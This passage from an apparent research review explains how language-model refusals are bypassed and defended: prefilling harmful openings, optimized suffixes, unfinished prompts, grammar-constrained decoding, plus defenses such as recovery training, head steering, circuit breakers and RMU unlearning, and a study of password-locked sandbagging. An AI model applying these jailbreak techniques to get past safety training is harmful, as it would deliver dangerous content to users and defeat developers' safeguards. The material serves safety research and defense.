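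Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of refusal openings on base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% when its answers were made to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same openings, the rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. The tendency to continue therefore also helps safety, because a reply that opens as a refusal usually stays one. Training can thus produce a model that looks safe in tests just by making such openings likely.

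A little arithmetic shows what this leaves exposed. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training cuts the probability that a model begins a harmful answer with h₁ from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it then completes the answer at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. But if an attacker supplies h₁, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.8. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when given the first forty.

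Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training affects little beyond the opening of an answer because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model itself produces, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalized for what it would have said after a different opening. This explanation is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look for the cause in the training dynamics.

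The evidence that the first tokens matter is stronger, because Qi and colleagues also intervened on them. They found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, which normally destroys its safety, changes its predictions most for the first few tokens. When they used a training loss that penalized changes strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for later ones, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

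The findings above concern models' outputs, not their internal mechanisms. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports a corresponding pattern inside six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models. Information about harm remained readable while the models reasoned, but the MLP outputs that push toward refusal were concentrated at the start of the answer.

### Training on answers that change course

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on the examples that human writers never produce. Each of their "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimizes

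0.2 × E[ −log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

The first term makes the refusal more likely after a harmful beginning. The second uses harmless instructions x′ with the model's own original answers y′, so that it stays useful. Only 256 harmful examples went into fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge of the results:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
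|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG), AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying how the model samples its tokens, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying how the model samples its tokens, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed, and a measure of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The training also raised D(k) at later tokens, though Qi and colleagues note that this divergence shows only that two models differ, not which is safer.

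On the HEx-PHI requests, which the prefilling tests also used, the defense protected best against prefilling, the attack that the examples imitate. The gain against suffixes makes sense because GCG searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely, and the model can now recover from such an opening. Suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, which suggests that they do more than produce an opening, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found with a different method. Unlike representation rerouting, which also targets harmful text partway through an answer, this defense has no objective for hidden states. Its design came from comparing output distributions and did not require locating a circuit.

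Later work found two limits to Qi and colleagues' training method. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied much longer harmful beginnings. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with the method refused 47–61% of requests, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The training therefore still helps well beyond the 100 tokens used in its examples, but it becomes less effective as the beginning gets longer. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* reports that the training makes a refusal the most likely continuation but leaves harmful tokens among the next most likely, so someone who controls the choice of tokens can still select them. The paper proposes training the model to give less attention to the supplied words.

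Standard methods alone have apparently not closed the gap. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeated the measurement on three models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. Training in stages suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as strongly as standard DPO and made the models more resistant to prefilling.

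Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also tested whether a model detects harm in an answer it is continuing. They interrupted harmful answers with the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. Well-aligned models then usually refused, even after long harmful beginnings. Linear probes on the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, much better than probes on the last token of the answer. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that refusal forms at the template tokens at the end of the prompt. A model can evidently hold the information it needs to stop, but mostly acts on it where a reply begins. The inserted tokens mark the start of a new reply, so they can trigger a refusal without removing the model's tendency to continue.

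### Heads that resist and heads that continue

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed search for the components behind this tendency. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with pairs of prompts that contained the same words. One prompt in each pair had a compliant opening at the end of the user's message, and the other had it just after the marker that closes the user's turn, so the model treated it as the start of its own answer. Deng and colleagues call the second arrangement a continuation-triggered jailbreak, but it is prefilling with a standard opening.

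Llama refused every request when the opening was in the user's message. Moving the opening out of that message raised the attack success rate to 16% on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct, three standard sets of harmful requests. Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from the opening's position.

To find the heads responsible, Deng and colleagues patched one head at a time, using a variant called path patching, and scored each head by

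Δ = KL(P_refused ‖ P_jailbroken) − KL(P_refused ‖ P_patched)

where each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token. If the jailbroken run is 2.0 away from the refused run, and patching a head brings it to 1.5, the head scores 0.5. This makes sense if the patch goes from the refused run into the jailbroken one. An earlier version of the paper describes the opposite direction, in which case a head with no effect at all would get the top score. The ranking therefore matters less than the direct tests that followed.

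Deng and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and zeroed each of them during the jailbreak. If the attack then succeeded more often, they called the head a safety head, and if it succeeded less often, a continuation head. They also amplified heads by multiplying their outputs. On AdvBench, changing three heads of either kind in Llama gave these attack success rates:

| Change to three heads | Safety heads | Continuation heads |
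|---|---|---|
| Zeroed | 34.0% | 11.2% |
| Unchanged | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Amplified | 4.4% | 64.2% |

Zeroing three random heads left the rate at 15.6%, so the located heads matter. Amplification shows that these heads can decide the outcome when pushed far beyond their normal activity, as with the bomb-making feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zeroing is closer to a test of what they do in an ordinary jailbreak, and without the three continuation heads the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds as often as before. Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises primarily from competition between the two groups of heads. The results show that this competition contributes, but the zeroing results are too weak to establish it as the primary cause.

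The heads are also named for their effect on attack success, not for what they compute. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each request was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama cut the share of harmful requests it recognized from 89.0% to 51.5%. Zeroing them in Qwen changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that Llama's safety heads help recognize harm and that Qwen's carry out refusal. The Llama result supports this fairly directly. In Qwen, amplifying the heads may have disrupted the model more generally, or it may have promoted "No" because the word is associated with refusal. The latter problem also complicated Zhao and colleagues' version of this test.

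Evidence on other models is mixed. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds a small number of heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which supports the idea that some heads work against safety. But *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 supposed safety heads in versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals of plain harmful requests. A head can matter during an attack without being necessary for refusal in general.

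The scoring is another reason for caution. Deng and colleagues stopped every answer after 32 tokens because they expected refusal or compliance to be clear early. It often is, but Haiku began giving instructions and then refused at the start of a new sentence, and the reverse also happens. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code models, 52 of 68 requests that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B initially had a 60–90% probability of refusing still ended in harmful content. A short cut-off can therefore miscount both kinds of answer. It is also unclear how Deng and colleagues judged the answers. They name GPT-4 as the judge in the current version of the paper, but in the earlier version they attribute the same three success rates for Llama to rule-based matching, and two such different methods would rarely give identical results.

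### Steering with the two groups

Deng and colleagues turned the two groups of heads into a defense called head competition steering (HCS). For each new token, the model computes its scores in three ways: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The defense combines them as

z = z_base + α(z_safety − z_cont)

where each z is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, and α sets the strength. The difference in parentheses is large for tokens that the safety heads favor and the continuation heads oppose.

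In a simplified example, the model chooses between two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer. If their normal scores are (1, 2), the chance of refusing is 27%. Suppose amplifying the safety heads changes the scores to (2, 1.5), and amplifying the continuation heads changes them to (0.5, 2.5). Subtracting the continuation scores from the safety scores gives (1.5, −1). With α = 2, the new scores are (1, 2) + 2 × (1.5, −1) = (4, 0), which raises the chance of refusing to 98%.

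Computing three sets of scores for every token takes a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues also distilled the steered model into a single model by fine-tuning an ordinary copy on the steered model's answers to the 520 AdvBench requests. The table compares both versions with standard safety fine-tuning and with steering on random heads. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model and defense | JailbreakBench attack success | MaliciousInstruct attack success | MMLU | IFEval |
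|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| Steering, random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Steering, located heads | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Distilled from steering | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Steering, random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
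| Steering, located heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distilled from steering | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

The most informative result is that random heads gave very little protection here, whereas in ASGuard they gave most of it, so the protection here depended largely on the analysis that located the heads. The formula adapts contrastive decoding, an existing method that contrasts one set of predictions with another. On Llama, the distilled model was no safer than a model given safety fine-tuning, but it kept more of its general ability, and on Qwen it did better on both measures.

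These figures may overstate the defense's effectiveness, because Deng and colleagues report choosing α from attack success on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the same sets they used for the final results. They also tested only the attack they had used to find the heads, and leave suffix, role-play and multi-turn attacks to future work. MMLU and IFEval do not measure whether a model has begun refusing harmless requests that look harmful, which was ASGuard's main drawback. The comparison also includes no model trained on recovery examples, the obvious alternative defense against prefilling.

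### Separating grammar from format

Deng and colleagues' opening was an unfinished sentence that also promised a list of steps, so the model could have been completing the sentence, following the format or supplying the promised steps. Nobody has tested which of these features the continuation heads respond to.

Kim, Park and Choi (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of grammar in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They made unfinished versions of 210 harmful questions, each trailing off into one of nine short phrases. Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they tested, the attack success rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for unfinished ones, counting any answer that their judge model scored above zero for harm. A stricter threshold lowered both rates but left a similar gap. When the models refused, they mostly finished the sentence first, as Haiku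 had, and telling them not to end the sentence delayed the refusal further.

Some of their other results are harder to explain by grammar alone. All nine phrases left the sentence unfinished, but those introducing a method or a numbered step were the most effective, while those suggesting a hypothesis or a correction made the models safer than the complete question did. The kind of continuation a phrase suggests must therefore matter too. The effect also depended on the chat template. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, leaving the question unfinished raised the rate from 32.9% to 57.9% without the template, but only from 16.7% to 18.2% with it. On Qwen3 4B, the gap was larger with the template.

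Kim and colleagues then looked for neurons involved in ending or prolonging a sentence. Doubling the activity of neurons associated with closing punctuation led to more immediate refusals, though quadrupling it produced unrelated text. Amplifying neurons associated with an instruction to keep writing led to more harmful answers. But in a separate test, amplifying these neurons made the models less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The neurons may therefore control refusal broadly and have no special role in completing sentences.

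Fine-tuning was less successful. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 1,000 unfinished requests with three kinds of ending. The model improved clearly on one of the three and became more vulnerable to most of the endings it had not seen. They suspect it learned to recognize a distinctive phrase. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples break off at random points in a harmful answer, which may make that shortcut harder to learn, but no one has directly compared the two kinds of training.

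The clearest evidence on format involves a different cause. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, studied a common tool that forces a model's output to be valid code. "Grammar" here means the rules of a programming language. At each step the tool removes every token that would break those rules and rescales the rest:

P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summed over the allowed tokens u

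If a model gives a 95% chance to a refusal in English, 4% to a harmful program and 1% to a harmless one, and the tool removes the refusal, the chances of the two programs become 80% and 20%. The harmful program is still four times as likely as the harmless one. The tool has removed the answer that safety training taught the model to give, but nothing has drawn the model into continuing. Across ten models, including GPT-5, the tool raised the attack success rate by more than 30 percentage points on average.

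The constraint explains why the model does not refuse in English, but not why it writes a harmful program when harmless ones are also valid. Zhang, Lu and Li argue that this is a case of mismatched generalization, because safety training covers refusals in natural language but never teaches the model which code to prefer. They therefore used DPO to train models to rank a refusal above unrelated harmless code, and harmless code above harmful code. After this training, attacks using the constraint succeeded less often than plain harmful requests had on the original models, and performance on ordinary coding tasks fell only slightly. They varied the programs used in training because a model that had learned only one safe reply, such as a refusal in a code comment, could not give it if an attacker's rules excluded comments.

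Researchers can still only infer whether a format also makes a model more likely to continue when it is free to refuse. A direct test would cut off harmful answers after either a complete sentence or a complete line of code, let the model write anything next, and compare how often it stops in each case.

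## Representation rerouting and the sources its authors name

Qi and colleagues taught a model to abandon harmful answers partway through by training it on examples of this. In the same month, June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues published a defense against the same weakness in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method acts on hidden states instead of words, training a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble its original ones. When the model then starts to write such text, its output typically turns into nonsense. They call the general idea circuit breaking and this version representation rerouting.

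The name "circuit breakers" is an electrical metaphor. Parts of Gray Swan AI's web page for the paper still use the alternative term "short circuiting". The method does not locate or cut a circuit in Mehrbod and colleagues' sense of the word, and it needs no map of the model's components.

### Harmful answers without their requests

Training uses a harmful set and a retained set of text. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They dropped any that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, which they needed for testing. The retained set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful, on which the model should stay as it is. For Llama 3, which already refuses most harmful requests, they also added examples of refusals to this set.

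When Llama 3 processes a plain harmful request, its activations are likely to reflect an impending refusal, so pushing them away from their original values could damage the existing refusals that the developer wants to keep. Zou and colleagues therefore add examples that contain only the harmful answer, with the request deleted. The model then processes the answer much as it would after a successful jailbreak, with nothing before it to trigger a refusal. On Llama 3, this change cut average attack success across six test conditions from 5.8% to 2.5%.

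### One training step

The original model stays frozen as a reference, while a copy learns through adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to its layers. Write h for activations on harmful text and g for activations on retained text. Each step minimizes

L = c₁ × ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new)) + c₂ × ‖g_old − g_new‖

The first term is the cosine similarity between the frozen model's activations and the copy's, passed through a ReLU. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the term stops pushing the activations apart once they are at right angles. The second term, an L2 penalty, is the ordinary distance between the two models' activations on text where the copy's behavior should not change.

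The weights shift during training. At step t of T,

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T)  and  c₂ = αt/2T

so training begins almost entirely with rerouting and ends with the two terms weighted equally. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. Halfway through, at step 75, c₁ is 7.5 and c₂ is 2.5.

Suppose at this step the frozen model's activation on a harmful token is (3, 4) and the copy's is (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. On a harmless token, the frozen model has (1, 2) and the copy has (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. The loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45, most of it from the harmful token. If later steps turn the copy's harmful activation to (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and so is the first term. Any other vector at right angles to (3, 4) would also make that term 0, because the loss penalizes similarity to the frozen model's harmful activation without setting a target for the copy's.

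Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting term at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one high-end processor, about as long as Mazeika and colleagues needed to optimize a single suffix.

### Results on two models

The researchers scored the answers with HarmBench's judge and checked its judgments by hand. The table gives attack success rates for some of the ten conditions they tested, with averages over all ten. R2D2 is HarmBench's adversarially trained version of Mistral.

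| Condition | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
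| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering of hidden states | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Rerouting cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%, as one would hope from training on answers that have already begun. These tests used generic compliant openings, and Zou and colleagues note that an opening with specific harmful content can be more effective. R2D2 did better than rerouting against translated requests and against suffixes, the attack it trained on, but much worse against prefilling and PAIR. This comparison isn't controlled, because the two Mistral models also differ in their earlier fine-tuning. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon overcame the defense against optimized input vectors, reaching a 100% success rate with a modified version of that attack in *Revisiting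 the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

General ability changed little. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the original Mistral model and 7.53 for the rerouted one.

It is less certain how much rerouting increases over-refusal. On 500 ordinary requests from real ChatGPT users, it raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. Few such requests look dangerous, so this is an easy test. When Park and colleagues later applied rerouting, the model refused most harmless requests that looked harmful. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because they used a different model and trained it to resist past-tense rewording. But the original test would probably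 have missed such a problem.

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a model that reads images and one that calls software tools. Images optimized to elicit harmful answers worked 91.0% of the time on the original image-reading model and 14.3% on the rerouted one. Forcing the tool-calling model to begin its reply with a tool call, a technique similar to prefilling, produced harmful actions for 82% of requests before rerouting and 14% after.

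None of these comparisons isolates the contribution of the hidden-state loss. To do that, Zou and colleagues would have had to fine-tune the same models on the same harmful answers with an ordinary output loss, for instance by teaching them to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues showed that such training can be very effective against prefilling, though they tested it on Llama 2. Part of rerouting's success may therefore come from its training data.

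### Which ingredients matter

Zou and colleagues compared several ways of moving the activations. The oldest alternative pushes them toward a fixed random vector, as in the unlearning method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Training Llama 3 with this loss did not converge. A version that draws a new random vector with positive entries at each step did converge, but the average attack success rate over six conditions was still 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

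On Mistral, RMU's loss converged and stopped more attacks than rerouting, leaving 2.8% successful instead of 7.0%, but the MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. Rerouting's cosine loss therefore offers a better balance and more stable training, but it is not always the safest choice. Zou and colleagues say that RMU's loss needs extensive tuning, so its failure on Llama 3 may be due more to the settings than to the idea.

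The retained refusals involve a similar compromise. Without them, attack success on Llama 3 fell further, to 0.6%, but general ability suffered.

The harmful training set has to cover the kinds of harm the defense is meant to block. Zou and colleagues divided the set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the category used for training. Protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category, and a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

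Rerouting is "attack-agnostic", as the paper describes it, only in the sense that the developer doesn't have to anticipate the kinds of attack, as adversarial training requires. The developer still has to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer, which is probably easier because forbidden subjects are easier to list than future jailbreaks. A model can still be vulnerable on a subject that nobody put in the harmful set.

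### Reading activations instead of changing them

If harmful answers have recognizable activations, a developer could monitor for them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this with probes trained on the same two sets of text. A probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged one, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probe blocked ordinary requests about as often as the rerouted model refused them.

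| Average attack success, five conditions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better on average, but the probes achieved most of the same reduction without altering the model. On Mistral, the neural network probe did slightly better than rerouting against handwritten jailbreaks and optimized input vectors. Much of the benefit may therefore come from acting on the whole answer, as both approaches do, and not only on the decision to begin it. Latent Guard, the monitor built by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, checks the request rather than the answer.

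However, the probes had an easier test. The gradient-based attacks targeted the model and did not account for the probe, whereas against a rerouted model the same attacks work directly on the defended weights. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using both defenses together. A probe could also allow the rerouted model's nonsense to be replaced with a message that the request was considered harmful.

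### From honesty to hazardous knowledge to jailbreaks

Zou and colleagues describe their method as building on representation engineering and extending RMU. The training target becomes simpler from each of the three papers to the next.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying models through patterns of activation across many neurons instead of individual neurons and their connections. They looked for directions that track honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other properties, typically by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and used them to change the model's behavior. Rerouting applies a new loss to one of their techniques, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains adapters to make the model's activations match a chosen target.

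Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied the idea to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and developed a training method meant to lower a model's score on them. In one version of the paper, they call the method CUT and compute a direction by subtracting the model's activations when it is told it is an expert at a topic from those when it is told it is a novice, or the reverse. Training moves activations on hazardous text along this direction and keeps them fixed on other text. In the conference version, they call the method RMU and use a random direction.

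| Method | Target for activations on unwanted text |
|---|---|
| LoRRA (2023) | h_old plus a direction found by contrasting prompts |
| CUT (2024) | h_old + c(h_novice − h_expert) |
| RMU (2024) | c × u, where u is a fixed random direction and c is large |
| Rerouting (2024) | anything at right angles to h_old |

Each method listed below LoRRA in the table keeps a second term that preserves activations on harmless text. CUT depends on a contrast that someone can interpret. RMU and rerouting don't require anyone to know what a direction means, because RMU uses a random vector and rerouting needs only the original activations.

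Li and colleagues intended unlearning partly as a defense against jailbreaks, arguing that a model without hazardous knowledge would have none to reveal even if jailbroken. In Yi 34B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%, and accuracy on MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. They also tried GCG on one biology question and one security question. It quickly extracted the answers from the original model, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after more than seven hours. This was a very small test, but Zou and colleagues would soon apply the same kind of training to harmful answers in general.

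This account of the method's origins is well supported. Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote all three papers, the dates fit, and the formulas show what carried over from each paper to the next.

### How much came from analyzing jailbreaks

The 2023 representation engineering paper includes a study of jailbreaks, which is the closest link between rerouting and an analysis of how attacks work. The researchers tested whether a jailbroken model complies because it fails to detect that a request is harmful. They extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna 13B using 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. The direction separated the two kinds with more than 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added a handwritten jailbreak or an optimized suffix. They concluded that the model still detected the harm and that something else made it comply.

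They then strengthened whatever the model had registered, using

h′ = h + sign(hᵀv) v

where v is the harmfulness direction. An activation on the harmful side moves further that way, and one on the harmless side moves in the opposite direction. Under the suffix, refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. This is an intervention as well as a reading, though it covers one model and two attacks and does not identify what the suffix changed.

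Zou and colleagues cite this kind of control as the earlier work most relevant to theirs. But the rerouting loss contains no harmfulness direction, and its design would be the same if suffixes had turned out to hide the harm. It assumes more generally that harmful answers have activations distinctive enough for training on some to affect others. Zou and colleagues mention sending activations toward a refusal direction as possible future work. The defense therefore came from general work on hidden states, with a jailbreak study as background.

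In a talk the same year, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) argued that refusal training fails because it teaches a model to make an initial decision about whether to refuse, and once an attacker gets past that decision, the model moves easily from one harmful state to the next. Zou did not trace a jailbreak to test this explanation, but it resembles what Lindsey and colleagues saw in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which kept answering after it had represented the harm. By then, the circuit breaker paper had already noted, without using an attribution graph, that a model can find it difficult to "reverse-course" after starting harmful content, and had cited earlier work on prefilling.

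Zou also said in the talk that rerouting is "not adversarial training". He is right by Mądry and colleagues' definition, because training includes no inner search for a damaging input or perturbation. Attacks still had some influence, since the researchers chose the training settings by testing candidates on attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

### The case for working from the top down

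The circuit breaker paper dismisses the main alternative, removing harmful circuits through bottom-up interpretability, in one sentence, saying that earlier attempts had proved insufficient and citing one of them. In that workshop paper, *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 Small from producing toxic text by cutting connections between its components. They trained a mask over all 11,611 connections to find a few whose removal would worsen the model's predictions of toxic text but not of other text.

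Cutting 12 connections lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, it fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced toxicity to 0.009 but made the model much worse at predicting normal text that followed a toxic passage. The 12 cuts barely affected that ability. "Insufficient" is a fair description of the result, but it is weak evidence against bottom-up methods in general, because it concerns one very small model and involves no jailbreaks, and the researchers used an automatic process to choose which connections to cut without first working out what they did.

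Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue more broadly that the field has failed because it rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They argue that any explanation a person can grasp must leave out nearly everything in terabytes of weights, and that the unusual cases it omits are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a DeepMind team that spent months finding components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that these explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. They add that sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that LOCA takes its features from, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

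Hendrycks and Hiscott list robustness to attacks as an achievement of representation engineering, and conclude that progress on safety does not require mechanistic understanding. Rerouting is good evidence for that conclusion, but it does not show that mechanistic work is useless. Showing that would require comparing the results of the two approaches. Hendrycks has a stake in the comparison because he co-wrote the representation engineering, unlearning and circuit breaker papers.

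Later work gives some support to each side. According to Lindsey's update of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of fully explaining models, a change in the direction that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended. But Deng and colleagues' defense against prefilling depended on the attention heads they had located, so searching for components can help defend against at least one attack. In *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat the two approaches as complementary, and Zou said in his talk that combining them could be interesting.

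Mechanistic researchers also answer, more practically, that someone has to find out what top-down training did to the model. A benchmark score can't show whether knowledge is gone or temporarily out of reach.

### What the training changes inside the model

*Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, examined this question for RMU, rerouting's predecessor. It predates Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, but it shows what the mechanistic approach can add. The researchers compared Zephyr 7B with a version that had undergone RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply from layer 8, where training had acted, and those of the unlearned model became much larger. RMU seemed to make the model incoherent by adding a large "junk" vector to the residual stream.

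To test this, they subtracted one model's average activation on hazardous prompts from the other's to get the junk direction, then removed it with the same projection that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. The model became mostly coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost performance on the biology questions and 45% on the security questions, so much of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the model. The rest stayed inaccessible, perhaps because training had repurposed neurons that used to carry it, though preliminary tests of that idea were inconclusive.

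Li and colleagues had found that linear probes recovered almost none of the knowledge from their unlearned models, and they took this more favorable result as a sign that their method did more than hide information. Their probes tested the CUT version, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the note shows how an intervention can reveal something that probes might miss.

Other studies help explain RMU's side effects. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows mathematically that pushing activations toward a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or meaningless answers. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the hazardous material can disrupt the answer to a harmless question, much like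 the trigger of a planted backdoor. RMU nevertheless remains a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compared it with a new method, which lowered scores on the hazardous questions further in Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B and preserved slightly more general knowledge.

Rerouted models show some of the same signs. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without rerouting. They diverged from layer 10, where the training had been applied, before the model had generated any text. The activations also often grew much larger, although the loss does not reward this. When Zou and colleagues disguised a key word in the supplied text, the change in Mistral came later, after it had begun to write. They say this is common under attack, and that the model starts writing harmful content but turns to nonsense before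 revealing anything useful.

A single subtraction may not undo rerouting as easily as it undid much of RMU. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. With only the password lock, a fixed intervention on the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers added rerouting on prompts without a password, the same intervention recovered nothing, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. They explain that rerouting breaks the simple linear difference between the locked and unlocked states. This fits the design of the two losses, since RMU pushes all hazardous activations toward one vector, which a researcher can find and subtract, while rerouting gives them no common target.

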